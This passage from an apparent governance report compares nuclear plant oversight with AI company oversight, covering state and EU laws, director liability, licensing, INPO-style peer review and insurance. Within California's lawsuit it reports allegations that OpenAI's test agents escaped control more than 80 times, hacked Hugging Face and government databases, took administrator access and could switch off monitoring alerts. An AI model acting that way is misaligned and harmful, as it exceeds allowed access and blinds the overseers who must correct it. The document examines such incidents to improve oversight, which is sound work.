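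Directors have reasons to hear about a faulty valve before the NRC grades it. The letters announcing serious findings are public, so investors and state officials read them. The utility also pays by the hour for the extra inspections that follow. The NRC is more lenient about problems that a utility finds itself, and usually issues no formal citation for a minor violation that staff have logged and are fixing. Fines matter much less than lost operating time. FirstEnergy's subsidiary paid a $5.45 million fine over the hole at Davis-Besse, while the two-year outage cost about $600 million in repairs and replacement power.

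In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise the oversight process and remove unnecessary burdens, so some of these steps may change. The order left the agency's power over licences in place.

### What the law asks of AI developers

No American official licenses AI models or the companies that train them, and no inspector is stationed at a developer's office. California came closest to stricter rules in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down fully and promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, share assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents (Goodwin,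 2025).

SB 53 and three other regimes bear most directly on the boards of AI companies.

| Regime | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Power to stop training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |
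| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | Usually none for a first violation; over $50,000 for each breach of an FTC order | Only through a settlement or court order |

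The American penalties are not small by nuclear standards, since the NRC's fines run to a few hundred thousand dollars per violation per day. But the state laws include nothing like a licence that an official could suspend. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul accepted left out this ban and followed California's approach more closely.

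Enforcing SB 53 also depends on the attorney general hearing about a problem. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes injury or major property damage. A model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards can also count, but the statute excludes evaluations designed to draw out such behaviour. A company could therefore dispute in good faith whether an incident like the Hugging Face breach was reportable. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and he can do little about an incident that the company decides not to report.

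Illinois has tried to reduce this dependence on what companies disclose. Its SB 315 will require yearly independent audits from 2028, which is more than California or New York requires of developers. California has also passed a law on AI auditors, which may help answer who is qualified to do the audits, a question the White House Accord left open. An audit could give directors an account of the company that management did not write. But an unfavorable audit matters only if someone acts on it, and these laws leave the decision about a model with the company.

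The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself and fine its provider. If it finds serious grounds for concern about systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million. But the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test. The EU's voluntary code of practice covers more of a model's life cycle. It also calls for companies to assign oversight of systemic risk to a committee of the board or another independent body. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI accepted only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

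The FTC confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An investigation imposes no duties, but the settlements that follow can impose requirements on a company's board. The FTC's 2019 privacy settlement with Facebook required an independent committee of directors and regular reports to that committee from an outside assessor. This is the closest an American regulator has come to writing the charter of a technology company's oversight committee, and it happened only after years of violations.

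Congress has passed no comparable law. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July draft would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed in November that stricter state laws should survive. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January, but Trump can still veto their bills. Other proposals include mandatory kill switches, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), which would at least show whether a model can be stopped. States may move faster than Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech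 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### California's suit against OpenAI

California already had older laws it could use. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over tests that nobody halted. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity whose safety committee can halt a release under a memorandum Bonta negotiated in 2025.

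Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, removed protections that its public models have, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI's agents:

- attacked or gained unauthorised access to databases of software code, public information websites and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information;
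- broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems;
- escaped the company's control more than 80 times during testing, by OpenAI's own admission to his office.

The last allegation is the most striking, but International Business Times UK, in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, cautions that these were cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents could do this, the problem went beyond badly built tests.

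The suit makes two claims, neither directly under SB 53. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it did so partly by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, a very old legal idea that covers harm to a whole community, such as a factory polluting a river. Bonta argues that the danger to anyone with a computer on the internet outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

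He wants the court to order changes, impose civil penalties, and make OpenAI return money or property gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if a court counted violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. The court order matters more. It would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. International Business Times' list of the remedies does not include an independent monitor, though a judge who ordered changes might well want someone to check them.

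OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the state seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that all the large AI developers have found, according to CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions, and that it would keep working with the attorney general. OpenAI has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents, but TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining Anthropic too. The fact that other companies have the same problem is also a weak defence to the charge that OpenAI misled the public about it.

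The dispute over documents shows most clearly what a state lacks without a licensing regulator. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), or in October, according to International Business Times. He says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has shared information constructively. A resident inspector at a reactor could read the entries in the corrective action program without a subpoena. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

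### Whether directors' duties fill the gap

Company law already obliges directors to oversee their company, so one could argue that AI companies need no special regulator to make their boards pay attention. Most large American companies, including OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic, are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts decide what duties their directors owe.

The modern duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them whether the company is obeying the law. The state's Supreme Court later held that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up any such system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides.

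Plaintiffs rarely win. The judge in Caremark called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. Shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, so carelessness is not enough. Because the claim belongs to the company, shareholders must first show, with specific facts, why the board could not fairly decide whether to sue its own members. Shareholders usually build the case from minutes and board papers, and in 2025 Delaware narrowed the records they can demand.

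Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had listeria in its factories for years, and three people died in 2015. Its board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report contamination. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit against the directors proceed. The company had argued that it followed government food rules and that inspectors visited its plants, but the court said this did not show the board itself had tried to monitor safety.

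In 2021, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss the subject regularly. After the first crash, the board treated the matter largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience and an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns.

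These cases give AI companies a strong reason to have a safety committee, put safety on every agenda and keep minutes, but a weaker reason to make the committee good. A board that meets and hears reports regularly has largely answered the first kind of claim, even if the reports are poor. A director who never learned about the agents' messages in May could not have consciously ignored them. The duty therefore does little to prevent the most common nuclear failure, in which staff rank a problem too low for it to reach the directors. Now that OpenAI has reported more than 80 losses of control, its directors would find it much harder to say they did not know.

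Most of the cases also depend on the company having broken a law. Hackers planted malicious code in software made by SolarWinds and reached thousands of its customers. Shareholders alleged that the board had gone about two years without discussing cybersecurity. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed their suit, finding poor oversight of a business risk but not bad faith or any violation of law by the company. A Delaware judge might view a board's failure to control a dangerous model in much the same way if no statute required the company to control it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could change that. Once a developer has a legal duty to follow its safety framework, directors who know of a breach and do nothing are much closer to the position of Boeing's directors than of SolarWinds', so even a weak statute would add to the pressure on directors.

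Going public, as Anthropic plans to do, adds further pressure. Under federal securities law, the directors of a newly listed company are personally liable for a material falsehood in its prospectus unless they can show that they took reasonable care to check it. This is much easier for plaintiffs than having to prove bad faith. Once listed, the company must describe how its board oversees cybersecurity risk and disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Shareholders can sue if the company knowingly or recklessly misleads them and the share price falls. A listing also makes it easier to enforce a public benefit corporation's promise to balance profit against other interests. Stockholders normally need 2% of the shares to sue over that promise, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough.

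All of these suits protect investors, and any money recovered goes to them or to the company. Hugging Face cannot bring a Caremark claim against OpenAI's directors. If a risky test turns out well for the company, shareholders have no loss to sue over, however much danger it created for others. The duty also does not apply equally to every developer. SpaceX, which took over xAI, is a Texas corporation, and Texas lets listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before bringing such suits. At SpaceX's size, a 3% minimum would exclude almost everyone but Musk and the largest funds.

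### Whether AI developers should need a licence

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale and withdraw licences from companies that broke its rules. But two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

Opponents of licensing say that the NRC can judge a reactor because engineers agree on what makes one safe and can estimate the chance that its core will melt. Nobody can calculate the chance that a new model will deceive the people testing it, so a licensing agency would have to guess whether to approve it. Licensing would also be slow. The utility building two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia waited almost four years for its licence, while AI developers release several models a year. Only large companies could afford the lawyers, and developers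 in other countries would carry on without permission. The agency would have to hire its experts from the few companies it regulated. A licence might also reassure directors and the public more than it should, as the NRC's oversight of Davis-Besse did.

The reply is that these objections apply mainly to approving each model, and the NRC does not regulate running plants that way. Under 10 CFR 50.59, utilities make thousands of changes without asking the NRC first. A licence for an AI developer could likewise cover the company and its testing environments, with conditions such as no outside connection during cyber evaluations, a person on watch with authority to stop the run, and an inspector with access to the logs. An inspector could check these conditions without knowing whether the model is deceptive. Regulators also licensed the first American power reactors before anyone had a good estimate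 of the chance of an accident. They relied on strong containment and distance from cities, and the first full study of the probabilities came out only in 1975. A threshold like the FRONTIER Act's would exempt nearly all small companies.

Licensing the company and its tests seems the better design, though some objections remain. It would not bind foreign developers, and the agency would still struggle to hire people who could tell a sound test environment from one with a hidden way out. An inspector who came from OpenAI and hoped to return might be slow to recommend stopping its work. Creating the agency would also require the support of Congress and the president, and Trump has preferred voluntary commitments.

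Even a narrow licence would change what directors ask about. If an official could suspend testing at OpenAI because a sandbox had an unapproved connection, losing a few weeks' work would cost the company far more than the penalties in SB 53, so the board would want to know about the connection before the official did.

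## Review by industry peers

Utility directors hear about problems at their plants from the NRC and from people who run other companies' reactors. INPO, the institute that the utilities set up after Three Mile Island, sends a team to grade each plant about every two years and shows the grade to the heads of the other utilities. It cannot fine a company or close a reactor, but executives still dread a poor grade, mostly for reasons outside INPO.

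### An INPO evaluation

INPO keeps its reports private. The fullest public description of its work comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which in 2011 considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and an evaluation took five or six weeks.

1. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data that the plant had sent. A third of them were INPO's permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities' plants just for that evaluation.
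2. The team spent two weeks at the plant, watching operators, maintenance crews and engineers at work and control-room crews on a simulator. If the schedule allowed, it also watched a start-up or shutdown. It looked at habits that run through the whole plant, such as how staff train and how they log and fix problems.
3. The team spent a week writing its report, and sometimes another week going over it with INPO's president. The report was not a checklist, because INPO did not want plants to aim at ticking boxes.
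4. At an exit meeting, INPO presented the findings to the utility's chief executive and senior managers. The plant then wrote down how it would fix each problem, and INPO kept a closer watch on weak plants and arranged help for them.
5. INPO graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

Each November, at INPO's annual conference, its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and showed them every plant's grade. Any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at that meeting. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1, the top grade, and did not mention the others. A former chief nuclear officer compared getting a 1 to winning an Academy Award. About 40 percent of plants had a 1 and another 40 to 50 percent had a 2, so even a 3 stood out.

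According to the oil spill commission, INPO showed its assessments only to chief executives and site managers, so a board normally heard about them from the chief executive, who had the most reason to soften them. Some utilities' charters partly fix this by having the board's nuclear committee review INPO's results or meet with INPO. INPO also trains directors through a course at Emory University's business school.

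INPO has changed its methods since 2011. By January 2019 it had tried out a revised evaluation at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota (USA Communications 2019, an industry newsletter). In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier 2026), Place, an INPO executive, explains that it now also monitors plants continuously. Every plant reports the same kinds of data, and INPO sorts the plants into four categories according to how much attention they need. Nearly 70 percent are in the category that gets the least, and INPO wants 90 percent there by 2030. Better data should show a slow decline sooner. But Davis-Besse's leakage figures stayed within the legal limit while acid ate through the reactor's lid, so INPO would be unwise to let data replace many of its plant visits.

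### Peach Bottom

The best public record of INPO confronting a utility's leaders comes from Peach Bottom, which the NRC shut in March 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. In January 1988 Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote a long confidential letter to a director of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner. The company gave the letter to the NRC, which now has it in its public files.

INPO found clear signs of decline at the Peach Bottom plant in December 1984 and told the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer. It returned early, a year later, and gave the plant a 5, the worst grade. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", wrote again because management had been defensive at the exit meeting, and met the two executives privately in April 1986. INPO raised the grade to 4 that October, five months before the NRC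 shut the plant down.

The oil spill commission gives INPO more credit for the Peach Bottom shutdown than the record supports. It describes a grade of 5 as triggering a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after getting one. It also reports that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order. But according to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), a paper by the NRC's senior staff official, the agency acted on information it received in March 1987 about sleeping operators and an unattended control room. Pate's chronology of the earlier years describes low standards and bad attitudes, but not sleeping operators.

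INPO had much more influence once the plant was shut. In August 1987 a special committee of directors asked Pate to brief them, and he told them that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and was "unlikely to change noticeably in the foreseeable future". Two weeks later executives told the NRC's commissioners that the trouble lay mainly at the plant. One of them had assured Pate that an outside consultant agreed. The next day the consultant's president told Pate the opposite, and said he had made this clear to the executives weeks before.

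INPO gave the plant another 5 that autumn. At the exit meeting of its head office review, the chief executive asked the team, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised. In December the company resisted letting INPO read its internal investigation. When INPO got access, it found seven inches of paper, mostly interview notes, with no written summary. One witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others described video games and rubber-band fights.

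In the company's covering note to the NRC on 29 January 1988, its president, John Austin, wrote that Pate's letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA, 2019). The chief executive retired early. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, a record at the time (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988).

Three years of private warnings to the chief executive had not changed how the company was run. The company changed because a closed plant was losing it money every day and a group of directors asked INPO for its opinion without going through management. An AI company's board could copy the directors by asking an outside reviewer to brief it privately each year.

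### What holds the system up

Utilities accept this treatment partly because an accident at one plant can hurt them all, including the well-run ones. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Germany closed all its reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, though nothing had gone wrong at the German plants.

Utilities also had little to lose by sharing advice. In 1979 most of them were local monopolies with prices set by state officials, so they didn't lose customers by helping another utility. About half of US reactors have since been sold to companies that compete in wholesale electricity markets, but operators still share advice, perhaps because every plant sells the same product and the methods for running one are fairly standard.

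Insurance gives utilities a financial reason to stay in INPO and earn good grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers damage to their plants and some of the cost of long outages. It requires policyholders to be active members of INPO or show how they will get equivalent oversight. No utility has ever left INPO, and the oil spill commission expected NEIL's board to discuss cancelling the policy if one did. NEIL's staff can read the grades at INPO's office but cannot take copies, and plants with better grades pay lower premiums. The NRC also requires reactor owners to carry about $1 billion of property insurance, so a utility that lost its cover would soon have trouble with the NRC.

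Liability for harm to the public works differently. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and later amendments, each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor in the country owes a retrospective premium, which is a payment due only after the accident. The maximum is about $158 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With 95 reactors paying:

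- 95 × $158 million = $15.0 billion
- $15.0 billion + $500 million = $15.5 billion

A 5 percent surcharge for legal costs can bring the total to about $16.3 billion. A company with 20 reactors could owe nearly $3.2 billion for an accident at someone else's plant, and running its own plants well wouldn't reduce its share. It can avoid the bill only by helping to prevent the accident, which gives it a direct interest in INPO's work. If damages exceed the pool, the companies owe nothing more and Congress decides what to do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap limits what companies pay but not how much harm an accident can do.

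Secrecy makes plant staff more willing to be frank. When INPO sends a lesson from one plant to the others, it removes the plant's name. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports it had received in confidence. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the quality of INPO's work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants without enough scepticism, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

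The NRC backs this system. INPO meets it four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. The NRC also lets an INPO-run programme accredit the training of plant staff, using five-member panels with three members from outside the utilities. Gallier quotes Place calling INPO a "self-regulator" that can look at areas the NRC seldom does, such as how well the head office is run. This mattered at Peach Bottom, where the head office was the problem.

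### Whether INPO made plants safer

US reactors have improved greatly since INPO began. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by 2000. The NRC's count of significant events fell from roughly one per reactor each year in the late 1980s to nearly zero. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because every utility joined at the start, leaving no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. Over the same period, the NRC tightened its rules on training, staffing and maintenance. Around a dozen reactors also closed, and losing the poor performers among them raised the average.

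*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Such a model depends on its assumptions about what plants would have done without INPO. Plants had strong reasons to improve anyway, since recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, Place told Camacho.

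In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman studied a related question with a proper comparison group. Many people had worried that companies buying reactors from regulated utilities would cut corners on safety, since they could keep any savings. Hausman compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. Safety did not get worse after a sale, and by some measures it improved. All the plants stayed in INPO and under the NRC throughout, so her results can't show what either body contributed. They do suggest that the profit motive can help safety when a plant earns nothing while shut down.

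That condition is much weaker in AI. An unreliable model loses customers, but one tested in a poorly isolated environment can still sell well. A developer that builds a stricter test environment may lose time and gain nothing.

INPO has also failed to prevent serious problems. It evaluated Davis-Besse and Millstone in the 1990s, while acid was collecting on the Davis-Besse reactor and managers at Millstone were resisting their engineers' warnings. Because INPO's reports are secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether its teams missed these problems or warned the companies, which didn't act.

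### Newcomers who hesitate

INPO now has to persuade companies that didn't experience Three Mile Island to join. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that businesses will question any cost that doesn't directly help their profits. Newcomers also worry about protecting their designs, so INPO has been drawing up confidentiality agreements to get them to talk.

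In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as an operating member (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026). It had received an NRC construction permit in March and still needs an NRC operating licence, whereas the companies in the pilot programme get their first authorisation from the Department of Energy. With so few cases this could be a coincidence, but it fits the view that companies join more readily when they face NRC licensing.

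The NRC may be reducing its own oversight, however. Its staff proposed in February to cut direct inspection hours at a plant by 38 percent, according to Nuclear News' *Power & Operations* (2026). Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, has justified plans for fewer inspections partly by citing the industry's own strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO's process is more intrusive, but Peach Bottom went through two years of it before the NRC acted.

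### The same supports in AI

AI companies are young, compete hard and guard their methods, so they resemble the reactor startups more than the old utilities. Akhil Bhardwaj thinks they should regulate themselves anyway. His October 2026 opinion piece, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, offers the nuclear industry as a blueprint and describes the largest AI companies as hostages of one another.

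Bhardwaj mainly means that when one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow. Utilities were hostages in a different sense, because a careless utility endangered the others without gaining any advantage over them. The others therefore had good reason to correct it. A careless AI company may gain a lead, which gives its competitors a reason to copy it. A rival's accident could even bring a developer new customers, since many businesses can switch models within days.

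A big enough accident would still hurt all the AI developers. The FTC's investigation already covers several of them, and one disaster might lead Congress to restrict them all. But that danger is hypothetical, whereas the utilities founded INPO after half a reactor core had melted. The Hugging Face breach harmed far fewer people than a disaster would, and California has so far sued only OpenAI over it.

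Antitrust law usually allows competitors to share safety information, but an agreement to delay products is much riskier because it restricts what customers can buy. According to the oil spill commission, oil executives wanted assurances about antitrust before they would copy INPO. An AI inspectorate could start by sharing test environments and incident reports at fairly low legal risk, but it would need legal protection before it helped companies agree on a slower pace.

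An engineer on loan from Google could learn trade secrets in two weeks at Anthropic. Michael Bromwich, then the federal official in charge of offshore drilling, raised the same worry with the oil commission, because drilling methods differ more between companies than reactors do. But a reviewer could check that a sandbox has no outside connection, read the alert log and time the staff's response without learning how the company trains its models. Retired staff and academics could do the most sensitive parts of the review. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the commission that "safety is not proprietary", though he seemed to see limits to copying INPO.

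The chief executives of five AI companies could easily meet in person, and each could name the worst performer without seeing a grade. But removing a company's name from a report would do little to hide its identity. Reviewers would also know that the staff of the company they were inspecting would soon inspect theirs, which could make both sides lenient. With 26 utilities, few pairs of companies depended on each other in this way. An AI body would therefore need a large permanent staff, which would be expensive because INPO's approach is to match industry pay.

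Nuclear operators have kept cooperating even when their governments are hostile to each other. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, includes Russian and Chinese plants, and INPO sends people to work at WANO's offices abroad. When the war in Ukraine led several utilities to leave WANO's Moscow centre, they moved to its Paris centre. A similar association that includes AI developers from rival countries is conceivable. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder problem because the developer no longer controls who runs them. Peers could review how the developer tested the model before publishing it, but not what thousands of users do with it afterwards.

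### The Forum and the proposed standards body

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks and helps fund outside research. Since 2025, its members have had an agreement to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum does not inspect, grade or penalise its members.

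Sharing incident reports is the part of INPO's work closest to what the Forum does, and the easiest to expand. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all had models reach real systems during tests in 2026, so a prompt notice from one could have led the others to check their own tests. Utilities learned the value of such notices from the stuck valve in Ohio. But sharing depends on a company recognising an incident and choosing to report it. OpenAI's staff did not understand the agents' messages when they first saw them in May, though an outside team might have.

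*Beyond Training* (2026) gives a pessimistic assessment of self-regulation as the industry now practises it, with the Forum as one of its examples. The paper rates how well various checks on running models would work under four kinds of governance, and self-regulation rates lowest. Self-regulation does best at keeping a model's written reasoning readable so that staff can monitor it, and is blocked where a check needs a trusted outsider to vouch for the result. The paper's definition of self-regulation excludes consortia with independent auditors or accredited laboratories, which could do better, so these ratings are not an argument against an AI version of INPO.

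Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) make a more hopeful case in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford paper that draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that voluntary groups can make good use of companies' expertise, and they make five recommendations to industry bodies such as the Forum and two to national regulators. Including regulators seems right, given how much INPO has relied on the NRC.

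The White House Accord adds only a promise that the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The heads of the utilities also meet, but at their meetings they see every plant's grade. Without inspections, AI companies would have to rely on what each one says about itself.

The companies' most ambitious plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, rather than on nuclear oversight. FINRA writes its own rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a FINRA-style body that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

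| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A board made up mostly of utility chief executives | Member companies | A board with independent experts and people from the open-model community |
| What it examines | How a company runs its plants | Nothing inside its members | The most capable models, before release |
| Grades | 1 to 5, shared among chief executives | None | Not settled |
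| Pressure on weak members | Peers, insurance premiums, notice to the NRC | Informal | Possibly a delayed release |
| Legal backing | Members need NRC licences | None | Would need an act of Congress |

Congress would have to act partly because the companies could otherwise face antitrust charges, according to Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026, in French). Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown, the function most likely to need legal protection. Trump and his allies in Congress were then opposing new restrictions on the industry. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He has a point, because expensive mandatory tests would be hardest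 on the companies with the least money. Nobody had the same complaint about INPO, whose members did not compete with one another and paid by the number of reactors they owned.

A test before release would also come too late for incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal evaluation. INPO's method of watching how a company works fits this danger better. A combined body could test models before release and also send a small team to each developer twice a year to look at its test environments, alerts and unresolved incidents.

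The oil industry's experience is a warning against letting a lobby run such a body. The oil spill commission advised drillers to keep their safety institute separate from the industry's lobby, the American Petroleum Institute, but in 2011 they set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside the lobby.

### Insurance as oversight

Since NEIL is part of what holds INPO together, some researchers want insurers to play a similar role in AI. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes the most detailed case. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores certain standards, charge more for risky behaviour and monitor its customers. That could correct several problems in AI: developers may ignore part of the risk because they could cause more harm than they can pay for, companies race for market share, and founders tend to be overconfident.

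Buying insurance can also make a company less careful, and critics cite many insurers that did little about it, including some that charged too little to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout concedes that ordinary insurance would probably not be enough. He wants the law to require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that normal policies exclude, through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual like NEIL. Without competitors, that insurer would have no need to attract customers by being lenient. He would bar a developer from buying its cover from an insurer it owns, since that would amount to insuring itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he states that it did not fund the research.

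His proposal, like the licence it might partly replace, depends on Congress. NEIL pays for damage to the utility's own plant, which every owner wants to insure. But the worst harm from an AI model would probably fall on other people, so a developer will want cover only if the law makes it compensate them. Kierans and colleagues suggest a bargain modelled on Price-Anderson, in which a cap on liability encourages companies to accept strict safety standards and federal certification. However, a cap set too low would leave victims without compensation and give developers less reason to be careful.

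If five AI developers each owed the nuclear premium of $158 million, the pool would be $790 million, less than the $1 billion in damage that California's SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe. Matching the nuclear pool of about $15 billion would require $3 billion from each. Setting a fair price would be even harder, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to work from. NEIL can consult INPO's grades, but an AI insurer would have to hire its own inspectors or find someone else who already had access to the developers.

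## Monitors ordered by regulators and assessors invited by AI companies

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations send assessors to work inside the company and test its models and safeguards. Nuclear plants have had similar outsiders for decades, and the NRC could make a utility accept them after a serious failure. How much they achieved depended on who chose them, who read their reports and what the utility stood to lose from a bad report.

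### Two outside teams at Millstone

By the summer of 1996, all three reactors at Millstone were shut. The NRC doubted that Northeast Utilities' records matched the plant and that workers could safely point out mistakes, and it issued a separate order on each issue.

Northeast Utilities was already searching for places where the plant, its procedures and its licence documents did not match. On 14 August 1996 the NRC ordered it to hire engineers independent of the company and its design contractors to check the results before any reactor restarted. The company paid, but the NRC had to approve the team and its plan. Sargent & Lundy, a Chicago engineering firm, reviewed Unit 3, and Parsons Power reviewed Unit 2.

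The engineers checked the company's search on a sample of safety systems, following each one from the licence through the design calculations to the pipes, operating procedures and test records. Any mismatch the company had missed was a sign that its search had been too shallow. The engineers sent their findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, so managers could not soften them before the regulator read them. The engineers also commented on the company's proposed repairs.

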